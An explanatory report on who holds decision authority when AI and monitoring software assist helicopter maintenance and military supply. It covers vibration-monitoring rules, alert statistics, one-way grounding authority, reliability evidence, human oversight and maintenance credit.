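# Decision authority for AI systems in safety-critical maintenance and military logistics

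## Who decides in maintenance and military supply

Decision authority is the recognised power to make a decision take effect. In aircraft maintenance, it includes the power to ground an aircraft, order a part for it and release it to fly again. In military supply, it includes the power to approve a request and send the goods. People still hold most of this authority, but software does a growing share of the work that leads up to decisions. For example, programs compare a gearbox's vibration with the record of similar gearboxes and warn that a part may soon fail.

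Most of these programs are advisory systems, whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. That is a choice about authority more than a limit of the technology. A program that recommends a new bearing could also order one, and a program that warns of a crack could take the aircraft off the flying schedule. The questions are which of these decisions people can hand over, what proof they should demand first, and who keeps the power to override a system, either by acting against its output or by stopping an action it has begun.

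### From fixed intervals to monitoring

Airlines at first repaired what had broken, and later inspected and replaced parts at set intervals. Rajamani's 2025 conference paper, *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, describes how researchers at United Airlines in the 1960s developed reliability-centred maintenance, a way of characterising how systems fail, and how the industry built shared guidance on scheduled maintenance. Rajamani cites two of those researchers, who reported that a major structural inspection took 4 million hours of labour on the Douglas DC-8 of 1958 and 66,000 on the much larger Boeing 747 of 1969.

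In predictive maintenance, engineers repair or replace a part when data suggest it will soon fail, rather than on a fixed schedule. Airlines spent $94 billion on maintenance, repair and overhaul in 2023, about 11% of their expenses, so they have a strong financial incentive to use it. Rajamani adds that most monitoring functions were installed on aircraft because they saved money and had no effect on safety, which spared them most of the regulatory scrutiny.

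A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) uses sensors and software to track vibration and use in a helicopter's rotating parts, many of which have no backup. UK and Norwegian operators voluntarily fitted vibration monitoring to their large North Sea helicopters in the early 1990s. In 1999, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) made it compulsory for passenger helicopters with more than nine seats. In its guidance for operators, *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018), the CAA credits the technology with a major role in the fall in accidents from rotor and drive failures, but presents this as its belief rather than a measured effect.

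### One worn bearing, link by link

Suppose that a bearing inside the main gearbox of an offshore helicopter has begun to wear, and a small pit has opened in its outer ring. Each ball that rolls over the pit strikes its edge, and the blow rings through the casing. The geometry of the bearing fixes the rate of the blows:

f = (n/2) × s × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, s the shaft's revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres run, and φ the angle at which they press on the ring. With ten balls, 50 revolutions per second, d one fifth of D and φ at zero, the balls strike the pit 200 times a second. The software filters the vibration signal, checks for energy at that rate and reduces the result to one number, an indicator of the bearing's health. Engineers chose the sensors and the method beforehand. Measurement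 is already automatic. The CAA expects a full set of data from every flight with more than 30 minutes in steady conditions, without any action by the pilot.

Diagnosis starts on the ground, after someone has downloaded the data. If an indicator is above its alert threshold, maintenance staff see an alert. They then study the trend, look at supporting indicators, compare other aircraft and, in unusual cases, consult the system's designer. Signals from inside a gearbox are weaker and noisier than those from an external shaft, and maintenance work can change them. The CAA uses the word "alarm" only for an alert that investigation has shown to require maintenance. Its target for a system that has settled into service is that no more than 5% of alerts become alarms. Software could take over much of the work of separating the alerts that require maintenance from those that don't.

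The CAA warns that some fatigue failures may become detectable only a few hours before the part breaks. Its guidance therefore allows operators at most 25 hours between successful downloads and assessments of a main indicator, and typically 10 hours when a component is under close monitoring. A fault that gives a few hours' notice could still appear and break the part within either interval, which is a good reason to download after every flight. A program could forecast how many hours a bearing has left, with a margin of error, but somebody would still have to decide what margin is tolerable, either at the time or in advance by writing it into the program.

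The recommendation is largely in the manual already, because the design organisation has to supply diagnostic steps for every alert. Under the CAA's *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system*, alerts are meant to show maintenance personnel that they need to intervene and help them work out how. Some alerts also call for a halt to flying until the reading returns to an acceptable level. The CAA expects these only for rotors and external shafts, where the manufacturer has already set vibration limits. Our bearing is inside the gearbox, so a person must decide whether its alert grounds the aircraft. The stricter kind of alert comes close to one-way authority, in which a system may impose the cautious action (grounding or inspection) but may not lift it.

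Next, stores staff find a replacement, and planners book a hangar and choose a date. Ordering and scheduling are the easiest steps to hand over to AI because a mistake mostly costs money and keeps the aircraft out of service longer. Airlines already use machine-learning forecasts to move repairs into planned downtime, according to *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, a trade-press survey from Military Aerospace. Postponing a repair can still affect safety, because a scheduling program that delays it by two weeks has in effect decided that the bearing will last that long.

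Release to service is the signed statement by an authorised person that maintenance is complete and the aircraft may fly. Under the CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, authorised certifying staff issue it before flight, after verification that the organisation has properly carried out all the ordered work and that no known non-compliance endangers flight safety. The CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* lists significant cracking of primary structure, signs of burning and the total failure of a system among these dangers. The certificate covers the work in the work order, so it does not guarantee that the aircraft is free of unnoticed faults, such as a worn bearing.

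American rules also specify who may approve a return to service. Part 43 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (2024), includes certificated mechanics among those people, and the eCFR's *Approval for return to service* forbids approval until the maintenance record contains the required entry. *RA 4812*, the UK armed forces' counterpart, also covers faults whose repair an authorised individual has deferred. GPMS, a supplier of health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), likewise states in its template manual for operators that the approved maintenance programme determines airworthiness.

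Software can change the evidence a person relies on when signing off maintenance. Maintenance credit is a regulator's approval to change or replace a required inspection or part life based on monitoring data. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025) uses the term "airworthiness determination" for cases where data from an approved monitoring system are the sole source for judging whether the monitored equipment is in a safe condition. A person may sign afterwards, but all the evidence about the equipment's condition comes from the monitoring system.

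The captain then accepts the aircraft and flies it without help from the vibration monitor. The CAA considers current systems not dependable enough for cockpit alerts. It also tells operators not to use live-streamed data to guide the crew from the ground, because this could increase the risk to the people on board. A false warning far out over the sea might lead a crew to make a worse choice than flying on.

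The last step, after the repair, is to check the diagnosis. When mechanics open the gearbox, they find out whether the bearing had a pit, and Rajamani calls such teardown findings the most direct check on a diagnosis. The CAA wants operators to report removed parts to the holder of the system's design approval, and wants the results of the investigation sent back to the operator. Without that exchange, nobody can tell whether an alert was well founded or correct by chance.

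### A request for supplies

A military supply request goes through a similar chain. For example, when a company of armoured vehicles needs diesel, the unit reports how much it has and how much it has used. Supply staff forecast consumption from the planned movements and send a request. Logistics staff at a higher headquarters check it against stocks and other units' requests. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the request and sets its priority. Transport staff then assign trucks, a route and a delivery time, and the unit signs for the delivery. Titles and procedures differ between armed forces.

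Software could count stock, forecast demand, draft requests, pick depots and plan routes. Approval is harder to hand over because it is mostly a judgement about who goes short and whether the delivery is worth the danger to the convoy, and past consumption is a poor guide to either. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, gives an example from maintenance that applies equally to supply. In a war of attrition, commanders may decide to give some vehicles only minimal upkeep because the enemy will probably destroy them soon. A program trained on earlier records might respond badly to such an abrupt change of purpose.

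### Four functions and a scale of authority

Both chains contain several kinds of work, and a single label such as "automated maintenance" hides the differences. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. For the bearing, information gathering is almost fully automatic and analysis is partly automatic, while people do nearly all the choosing and acting.

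Engineers in the monitoring field use another breakdown, which Rajamani sets out as sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis, and action or display. It suits equipment design but is less useful for questions of authority, because it puts showing a technician a warning and acting on that warning in the same category.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging any allocation first by its effect on human performance, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They reasoned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. Vibration monitoring, for example, created the job of sorting alerts. It is more doubtful that the model predicts how people behave. In a reply to another human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions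 often fail to match real-life observations. The four functions are safer to use for keeping track of who does what than for predicting behavior.

Three levels of authority are enough to describe how an AI system chooses and acts. At the lowest level, the system advises and a person "in the loop" approves each action before it happens. At the middle level, the system acts unless a person "on the loop", who supervises it and can intervene, vetoes the action. At the highest level, the system acts without review. Researchers have proposed finer scales, and the European aviation regulator has its own AI levels.

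The middle step gives a planner a real veto only when there is enough time to use it, such as a day to cancel a gearbox order rather than two seconds. A system can also have different steps for different actions. An operator could let a program ground a helicopter without review but only advise on releasing it to service, which is another example of one-way authority.

### Four kinds of software

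The term "AI" covers too many types of system for there to be a single answer to who decides. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type often does not apply to another, and that people should name the type they mean. Four types matter in maintenance and military supply.

The simplest way to trigger a warning is a fixed threshold, where the system warns when vibration exceeds a certain level. The CAA also describes thresholds based on the experience of a whole fleet, and thresholds that a system learns for an individual helicopter. Learning a threshold can simply mean recording healthy readings and setting the threshold some distance above them. A technician can see exactly why such a system issued a warning.

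Statistical anomaly detection scores how far many indicators, taken together, differ from normal. It mainly needs data from healthy machines, which is plentiful, but a high score does not identify the fault. In 2018 the CAA said only that operators might use indications of abnormal data once the technique had matured.

Machine learning fits its own rule to past examples, often thousands of them, and can link a pattern of readings to a particular fault or a remaining life. The US Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) uses this approach. Wood and colleagues argue that when an aircraft is lost in a catastrophic failure, its data may be lost too, so the worst failures may be the least represented in the training data. They give no measured case, but their argument is a good reason to ask what a training set leaves out.

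A language-model agent is a program that predicts text and has permission to use other software. It could read a technician's notes, search the manual, fill in a work order and send it. Wood and colleagues see little danger in GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses a language model mainly to find policy documents. They criticize generated text much more harshly, regarding all of it as fabrication that often happens to be true. That seems too strong for a summary read alongside the manual page, but it is a fair warning about a torque value for a bolt that nobody checks.

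Much of the experience with ignored or absent warnings comes from threshold alarms and older statistical monitoring, so it is good evidence of how people treat warnings but much weaker evidence of how often a machine-learning system would give the right one.

### Errors by the machine and by the person

A false alarm is a warning when there is no fault, and a missed detection is a fault that triggers no warning. Lowering the warning threshold generally reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The CAA uses "false alarm" more narrowly, for a mistaken warning that leads to unnecessary maintenance, and calls one that takes up only investigation time a "false alert".

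A review in the mid-1990s found that vibration monitoring detected about 70% of the failure modes that occurred on the components it was designed to monitor, and the CAA has since treated that figure as a minimum. Because a system that meets this minimum can still miss about 30% of failure modes, the absence of an alert does not show that a component is sound. The CAA also set a target of no more than one alert leading to maintenance action per 50 flight hours, and warned operators not to reduce false alerts by setting thresholds so high that the system misses real faults.

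People also make errors when they use automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or miss a problem it didn't flag, despite contrary evidence. Under-reliance is ignoring or rejecting an output when following it would have been better. The same technician can do both, trusting the system too much when it raises no alert and later closing an alert too quickly because the previous nineteen came to nothing.

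The right to override the program does not correct either tendency if the person who holds it sees only the program's conclusion. For HUMS, the CAA says maintenance staff must have direct access to the vibration data because they are responsible for releasing the aircraft.

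## What probability and cost say about handing over a decision

Whether a system or a person should have the power to ground an aircraft depends partly on how common the fault is, how often the system detects it, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much loss each mistake causes. The example below uses illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Real detection rates have to come from tests on recorded and seeded faults, and real figures for how often people dismiss alarms have to come from experiments and surveys.

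### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 1 flight in 10,000 would start with a fault that causes an accident unless someone finds it first. A monitoring system detects 95% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy aircraft. In a million flights, 100 aircraft have such a fault, and the system issues an alert for 95 of them. It also issues alerts for 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy aircraft. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about 1 in 106.

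Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any set of rates:

P(fault, given an alert) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Here p is the share of flights with the fault, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. When the fault is rare, most alerts come from healthy aircraft. Even perfect detection would only raise the chance that an alert is real from 1 in 106 to 1 in 101, so designers who want more believable alerts have to cut false alarms.

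The alert is still very informative. It raises the probability of the fault by a factor of 94, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 1 in 198,000.

In *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), Parasuraman and Hancock calculated how often car collision warnings would be false. If a system detects over 99% of impending collisions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but only 1 event in 10,000 is a real threat, then only 1 alarm in 50 is true. They also used a simulation based on traffic sensors on a highway in Albuquerque, which gave 173 potential crashes per million stops by a lead vehicle. At that rate, even if a system caught 99.99% of threats and gave a false alarm in only 1 of 10,000 safe events, about one in three of its alarms would be false.

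### When a doubtful alert is worth obeying

Let an inspection cost $5,000 and an accident $50 million. If the probability of an accident without an inspection is P, flying on costs P × $50 million on average. Inspecting is cheaper when

P > inspection cost / accident cost = $5,000 / $50 million = 1 in 10,000

The rule assumes that the inspection always finds the fault. If it finds only half of them, the threshold doubles to 1 in 5,000.

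Only 1 alert in 106 indicates a real fault, but that probability is still far above either threshold. Obeying 106 alerts costs $530,000 and prevents, on average, one $50 million accident.

Parasuraman and Hancock instead advised designers to set the alert threshold high enough that alarms are true more than half the time, as they thought alarms clearly should be if people are to heed them. Under the bell-curve model they used, raising our system's threshold until half its alerts were real would cut the share of faults it detects from 95% to about 54%. Over a million flights, this would save roughly $50 million in inspections, but missed faults would rise from 5 to 46, at an extra cost of about $2 billion.

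The sensitive setting prevents more accidents as long as technicians act on at least 57% of the real alerts, because 57% of 95 is about 54. If they act on fewer, the operator would do better with the higher threshold.

There is good reason to worry that technicians will ignore alerts if most of them are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how frequent false alarms lead people to ignore automated advice, and cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare. A technician who handles one alert a week will meet a real fault about once every two years, and there is a 62% chance that the first 50 alerts will all be false. The technician would then be right to think the next alert is probably false, but should still inspect if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 10,000.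 A few dozen alerts are too few to show whether it is, so the operator should set the policy from fleet data and not leave it to each technician's experience.

The answer also depends on the cost of grounding the aircraft, which can include cancelled flights and compensation. With no other evidence, the alert is worth obeying as long as that total cost is below about $470,000, which is 1/106 of $50 million. If the fault would lead only to a $200,000 engine repair, the expected loss is under $2,000, and a $5,000 inspection is not worth the money.

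Mission need works in the same way. Suppose a military helicopter is due to evacuate casualties, and cancelling the flight carries a 2% chance of a loss that commanders value at $50 million. Grounding the helicopter then costs $1 million on average, and it should fly. The arithmetic is simple, but somebody must first decide, by other means, what value to put on the casualties and the crew.

### What human review adds and removes

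Requiring a technician to approve each grounding the system proposes, as many people would first think to do, can reduce the number of faults caught. If the system alone detects 95% of faults and technicians dismiss 20% of its true alerts, overall detection falls to 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, so 24 of every 100 faults are missed instead of 5.

Review also has a benefit, because technicians reject false alarms. If they reject 90% of them, which is a generous assumption, they dismiss 9,018 of the 10,094 alerts, including 19 that concern real faults. About one in 475 dismissed alerts then involves a dangerous aircraft, a rate more than 20 times the threshold for inspection. Even with reviewers this good, review leaves the operator worse off unless a grounding costs more than about $105,000.

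Even if the machine detected every fault, the pair would still miss 20% of faults with the same reviewers. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived this limit for radiologists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. The radiologist makes the final decision, so better software can't lower the rate of missed cancers below the radiologist's own miss rate on films the software marked correctly. In their hypothetical example, cutting the software's misses tenfold on easy cases lowered the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases, which were much rarer, lowered it to 17.1%.

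Now suppose that either the system or the technician may ground the aircraft. The technician examines every aircraft, not only those with alerts, and finds 70% of faults. If the technician also finds 70% of the 5% of faults that the system misses, together they miss 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of all faults.

The chance that both miss a fault depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Strigini and colleagues write this probability as the product of the two average miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the two tend to fail on the same cases. If 10% of faults are hard to find, for example, the system might miss 41% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest, while the technician misses 75% and 25%. Their average miss rates would be 5% and 30%, but together they would miss 3.3% of faults, more than twice the 1.5% expected from independent errors.

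Blind spots shared by people and AI are common enough to take seriously. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. If a technician and a program rely on the same badly mounted gearbox sensor, both may be wrong at once. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models an error called "correlation neglect," in which the person treats the machine's agreement as independent confirmation and so counts the same evidence twice.

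Operators can reduce one source of shared error by having technicians record their own judgement before they see the alert. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes independence as an idealised case in which neither the human nor the machine sees the other's output. Even then, both can still make the same errors, because some faults are hard for both to judge.

### One-way authority and its price

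In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected value of each. The calculation uses each one's miss and false-alarm rates, the probability of failure, the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones. The table applies this method to a million flights. It assumes that errors are independent, that the technician wrongly grounds 0.5% of healthy aircraft, and that the technician's time costs nothing.

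| Who can ground the aircraft | Missed faults | False groundings | Total cost if a grounding costs $5,000 | Total cost if a grounding costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician alone | 30 | 5,000 | $1,525 million | $2,007 million |
| System alone | 5 | 10,000 | $300 million | $1,259 million |
| System, if the technician agrees | 24 | 1,000 | $1,205 million | $1,308 million |
| Either one | 1.5 | 14,900 | $150 million | $1,580 million |

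When grounding an aircraft costs little, letting either the person or the system ground it costs half as much as the next best arrangement. This is the argument for one-way authority, in which the system may ground an aircraft but may not clear it to fly.

The ban on letting the system clear aircraft follows from the same numbers. The technician finds 3.5 of the 5 faults that the system misses, and the system issued no alert for those aircraft. If the system could lift a grounding whenever its own reading looked normal, it would release exactly those aircraft, and misses would go back up to 5.

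People's authority should be limited too, so that they can lift the system's grounding only on new evidence, such as an inspection of the gearbox. If a technician can instead cancel the grounding after a second look at the same data, and dismisses 20% of true alerts, 20.5 faults per million flights get through.

There are about 150 false groundings for every real one. A squadron launching 20 aircraft at once has a 26% chance that a false alarm will ground at least one. Once a grounding costs more than about $35,000, the technician's extra false alarms cost more than the extra catches save, so using the system alone is cheaper. Above roughly $105,000, requiring the technician's agreement is cheapest of all.

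These figures were also calculated as if errors on one aircraft were unrelated to errors on another. A faulty software update could raise every reading in the fleet and ground all the aircraft on the same morning. An operator who grants one-way authority therefore needs a fast way to recognise an error shared across aircraft, and a person with the power to lift the groundings it caused.

One-way authority also works only if the system controls every route to the action. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) treats a veto as a restriction on particular routes, separate from approval. A program might block the electronic release form while a paper form still allows the aircraft to fly. The paper also counts the power to change thresholds as authority. Someone who raises the alert threshold before a busy week can release aircraft without signing for them.

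Finally, one of the two actions has to be the cautious one. Grounding a passenger helicopter on land is usually cautious. Neither withholding ammunition from a unit under attack nor sending a convoy down a dangerous road to deliver it is cautious, because either mistake can kill people. One-way authority is therefore much easier to justify in civil maintenance than in military supply.

### How long a clean record has to be

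Before operators hand over a decision, they will want proof that the system rarely fails. Suppose that it has run for n hours with no failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 100 helicopters each fly 1,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 100,000 hours in total. One year without a failure supports a claim of less than one failure in about 33,000 hours. To support a claim of less than one in 10 million hours, the same fleet would need 30 million failure-free hours, which would take 300 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

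The problem is worse for missed detections, because they can only happen on flights with a fault. Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses less than 5% of faults requires it to detect 59 in a row. At one fault in 10,000 flights, that takes about 590,000 flights, and someone has to confirm each fault without relying on the system.

Shorter tests require additional assumptions. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs without a failure may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. If the only assumption is that the trials are independent, that takes 22 runs, and 14 give only 77% confidence. An engineer might make up the difference with knowledge of how a mechanical part wears. It's harder to see what similar knowledge could be used for a program that learned its rule from data.

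A thousand test flights may also not be independent if they follow the same few routes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who suspects that test results are linked. In one of its examples, more failure-free tests eventually reduce confidence in the claimed failure rate, because a very long run of successes can be a sign of repetitive tests as well as of reliable software. The effect disappears if the assessor starts with some confidence that the software has no faults at all. This confidence has to come from something other than the test record. In the paper's example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, it is 70%.

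*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, says it is well known that operating experience alone cannot make a convincing case for ultra-high reliability. It supports combining test results with earlier evidence, such as the record of a previous version, and warns against extrapolating a trend of improvement. Every substantial update raises the question of how much of the old record still counts. If a supplier retrains a machine-learning system each month, it may never build up a long record for any one version.

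A system that can only ground aircraft needs less evidence of reliability than one that can release them. The operator will notice within weeks if a system grounds too many aircraft, but the first sign that a system wrongly clears one in a million may be an accident.

### Letting the system decide only when it is confident

Many proposals let the system decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. Under the cost rule, a program could clear an aircraft by itself when it estimates the probability of a fault at below 1 in 10,000, and pass all other cases to a technician.

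This works only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that faults occur as often as its stated probabilities imply. If its stated probability is 1 in 10,000 but the true rate is 1 in 1,000, each clearance carries an expected loss of $50,000 to save a $5,000 inspection. By the same 3/n rule, the operator would need about 30,000 such clearances with no fault among them to check that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

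*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that uses cases with known answers to build, for each new case, a list of possible answers that will include the right one at least, say, 99% of the time. The method does not rely on the program's own probabilities being accurate. If the list has one entry, the system accepts it. If it has several, the system sends the case to the human expert best suited to it, judging by each expert's past errors.

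The guarantee is weak for rare faults because it is an average over all cases. In the worked example, a program that called every aircraft healthy would be right on 99.99% of flights, well above 99%, but would miss every fault. A useful guarantee would have to hold separately for faulty aircraft, which again requires many examples of faults.

The method also assumes that the cases used for calibration resemble those the system handles later. A new gearbox variant or a move from the North Sea to the desert could break that assumption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the effect of changed conditions on models that interpret satellite images. On familiar data, setting aside the 10% of cases in which a model was least confident improved accuracy on the rest. As conditions changed, this benefit shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, setting cases aside reduced accuracy on the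 rest. Because the models were making errors with high confidence, their confidence scores could no longer be used to identify the cases that needed a person. Nor could the scores be used to detect that conditions had changed.

The size of the effect may differ between satellite images and gearbox vibration data, but the mechanism doesn't depend on images. A system whose authority depends on its own confidence needs a separate check that the aircraft, sensors and operating conditions still match those in its calibration data. When they don't, people should take over all of its clearance decisions.

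### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

Whether a real technician achieves the two percentages used so far depends on the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions.

- **Causal power:** they can make a difference to the outcome. A technician whose objection never keeps an aircraft on the ground has what the paper calls a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work.
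- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action. For a gearbox alert, this includes the aircraft's recent repairs as well as the vibration data.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that anyone's attention would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk. A manager whose bonus depends on punctual departures has a reason to want the alert to be false.

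The first three conditions are also the paper's test of moral responsibility. So an operator who requires a technician to catch the system's errors, but doesn't provide the data or time to do so, can't fairly blame the technician for missing them.

Some remedies have drawbacks. Requiring a written explanation for every override may make technicians more careful, but it may also discourage them from overriding when they should. Withholding the system's output until they have made up their own minds protects their independence but takes longer. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) therefore relies more on design. It recommends that people be able to reject an output without disrupting the workflow and see which model, data and rules shaped it. It also recommends that doubtful or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level, and that no output directly trigger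 a strategically consequential action. That last rule would probably allow a system to ground one helicopter, but it might not allow it to ground a whole fleet during a war.

Critics doubt that such measures are enough. They object, as Sterz and colleagues report, that there is little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. The critics also find it ironic that organisations buy these systems because people make mistakes, then appoint the same people to catch the system's mistakes. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who warn that combinations of people and machines "can exacerbate the worst of each". The worked example fits this warning, since the reviewers raised the miss rate from 5% to 24%.

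Sterz and colleagues describe the overall record of human oversight as mixed, and cite cases in which operators did find errors made by automated systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight can easily fail, and that bad design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They propose spreading the work over several levels, with some people checking individual outputs and others looking for patterns over days or weeks. That would help with the dismissed alerts, because an analyst with the whole fleet's inspection findings could notice that one in 475 was real, which no technician would.

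The rates in these calculations have to be measured, and they may change once the arrangement does. A technician who knows that the system can ground aircraft may check them less carefully. If the technician's catch rate on the system's misses fell from 70% to 10%, total misses would be 4.5%, hardly better than the system alone. Trials can mislead in a similar way. Strigini and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, but the trial they discuss included a much higher proportion so that the trial would be reasonably short, and this may have changed how the radiologists behaved. A technician who expects a fault in every third gearbox will probably look harder than one who hasn't seen a real fault for two years.

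## Civil certification rules and the limits they set

Civil aviation rules specify who may sign for a repair, what a manufacturer must prove about a monitoring system, and which inspections that system may replace. The rules are good evidence of who has formal authority but poor evidence of how people make decisions in practice, because a mechanic's signature is equally valid whether the mechanic copied a program's conclusion unchecked or studied the vibration data for an hour.

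### Who may sign for an aircraft

In the United States, 14 CFR 43.7 allows certificated mechanics, repair stations, airlines and manufacturers to approve an aircraft for return to service, each within limits. A private pilot may approve simple preventive work, such as changing a tyre, on their own aircraft.

Repair stations and airlines are companies, so an individual has to sign on their behalf. Mechanics must be at least 18, read and speak English, and pass written, oral and practical tests. They may use their certificate for a job only if they understand the current manuals for that job.

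Software can't sign off maintenance work under US aviation rules because it can't hold a mechanic's certificate and doesn't meet the definition of a "person", which covers individuals and organisations such as companies and government bodies. No provision excludes software by name. The FAA can also revoke a mechanic's certificate for a false maintenance entry, a penalty with no obvious equivalent for a program.

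Part-145, the European Union's rules for maintenance organisations, leads to the same result. The approved organisation authorises certifying staff, who release the aircraft on its behalf. They must be at least 21, have six months of relevant experience in any two-year period, and take regular training, including in human factors. After heavy maintenance in a hangar, other qualified staff confirm that the individual tasks are complete, and then one of the certifying staff signs for the whole job. That signature already depends on many people's work, and software could do part of that work without changing who signs.

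The rules also restrict which software recommendations a mechanic can follow. US mechanics must follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the FAA. A mechanic can't lawfully use a torque value that differs from the manual's just because a language model produced it.

Grounding an aircraft, unlike releasing one, does not require a licence. An airline can adopt a procedure under which an alert takes an aircraft off the schedule until certifying staff have investigated. Release-to-service law therefore leaves room for an AI system that can ground aircraft but not release them.

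### How monitoring earns maintenance credit

Maintenance credit is the main legal way for monitoring to gain authority. A person still signs, but no longer does the inspection that used to inform the signature.

Suppose the manual requires a mechanic to inspect our gearbox bearing every 100 hours with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube, and the operator wants to replace the inspection with vibration monitoring. Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15), part of the FAA's Advisory Circular 29-2C on large helicopters, describes how to get approval. The applicant first defines the credit by stating which inspection would end, which faults that inspection was meant to find, and what staff would do after an alert.

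The applicant then works out what would happen if the system missed the fault or gave a misleading reading, tracing the error from the sensor to the ground computer and the technician. The applicant's burden is light if the bearing's failure would only force an early gearbox repair, but very heavy if it could stop the rotor, because regulators generally want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, the fleet of 100 helicopters in the earlier example would need 30,000 years without a failure to prove that rate from experience alone. Applicants therefore have to show how they designed and tested the equipment as well as how it has performed.

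An independent safeguard can reduce the certification burden on a vibration monitor. A detector that catches metal chips from the bearing being monitored might serve as that safeguard, as long as it doesn't miss the same faults as the vibration monitor.

Next, the applicant has to show that the indicator responds to a worn bearing. For serious hazards, MG 15 calls for direct evidence, such as tests on deliberately damaged parts or cases in which mechanics opened a gearbox and confirmed the diagnosis. Thousands of readings from healthy gearboxes can't provide this evidence. The ground computer is often an ordinary commercial machine, so the FAA also wants an independent way to check its results. The operator then introduces the credit under controlled conditions, for example by continuing some inspections and comparing the findings. The manufacturer adds the new procedure to its maintenance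 instructions.

Before credit is granted, a mechanic inspects the bearing every 100 hours whatever the monitor shows. Afterwards, the mechanic inspects it only if there is an alert, so the absence of an alert in effect clears the bearing to fly. A system that could only add caution can now also remove some, so the missed-detection rate matters much more once an operator asks for credit.

Credit can also extend the life of a part. Engineers often estimate fatigue by adding up the share of life that each kind of load uses:

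D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of times the part has carried one load, N₁ the number of times it could carry that load before failing, and so on for the other loads. The part must come off before D reaches 1. Suppose that the manufacturer assumed hard flying that uses 2% of a part's life every 100 hours, and so set a limit of 5,000 hours. If monitoring shows that a helicopter uses only 1.25% every 100 hours, the operator could ask for 8,000 hours. But if the software fails to recognise a fifth of the damage, the true limit is 6,400 hours, and the part would fly 1,600 hours past it. (The numbers are invented and leave out the safety margins that manufacturers add.)

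MG 15 concerns the design, while the FAA's Advisory Circular 43-218, on integrated aircraft health management, covers the operator's side. An airline needs FAA authorisation to rely on such a system in its maintenance programme, because a good diagnosis is useless if the data never arrive or nobody acts on the alert.

For airliners, credit can enter even earlier, when manufacturers, airlines and regulators use a method called MSG-3 to draw up the first maintenance programme for a new type. For each important item, they ask whether the crew would notice a failure and whether it would affect safety, operations or only cost. They then choose a task, such as lubrication, inspection or replacement. In 2018, the international board that oversees the method agreed to add a step for deciding whether health monitoring can achieve the purpose of that task. If it can do so fully, an airline may use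 monitoring instead. If it can do so only in part, the airline combines monitoring with a reduced manual task. An airline without the equipment keeps the original task.

None of these routes was designed specifically for machine learning. An applicant could in principle seek credit for a learned model, but would have to prove the same things about it.

### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it shares work with the person using it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists four broad levels. At Level 0, software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

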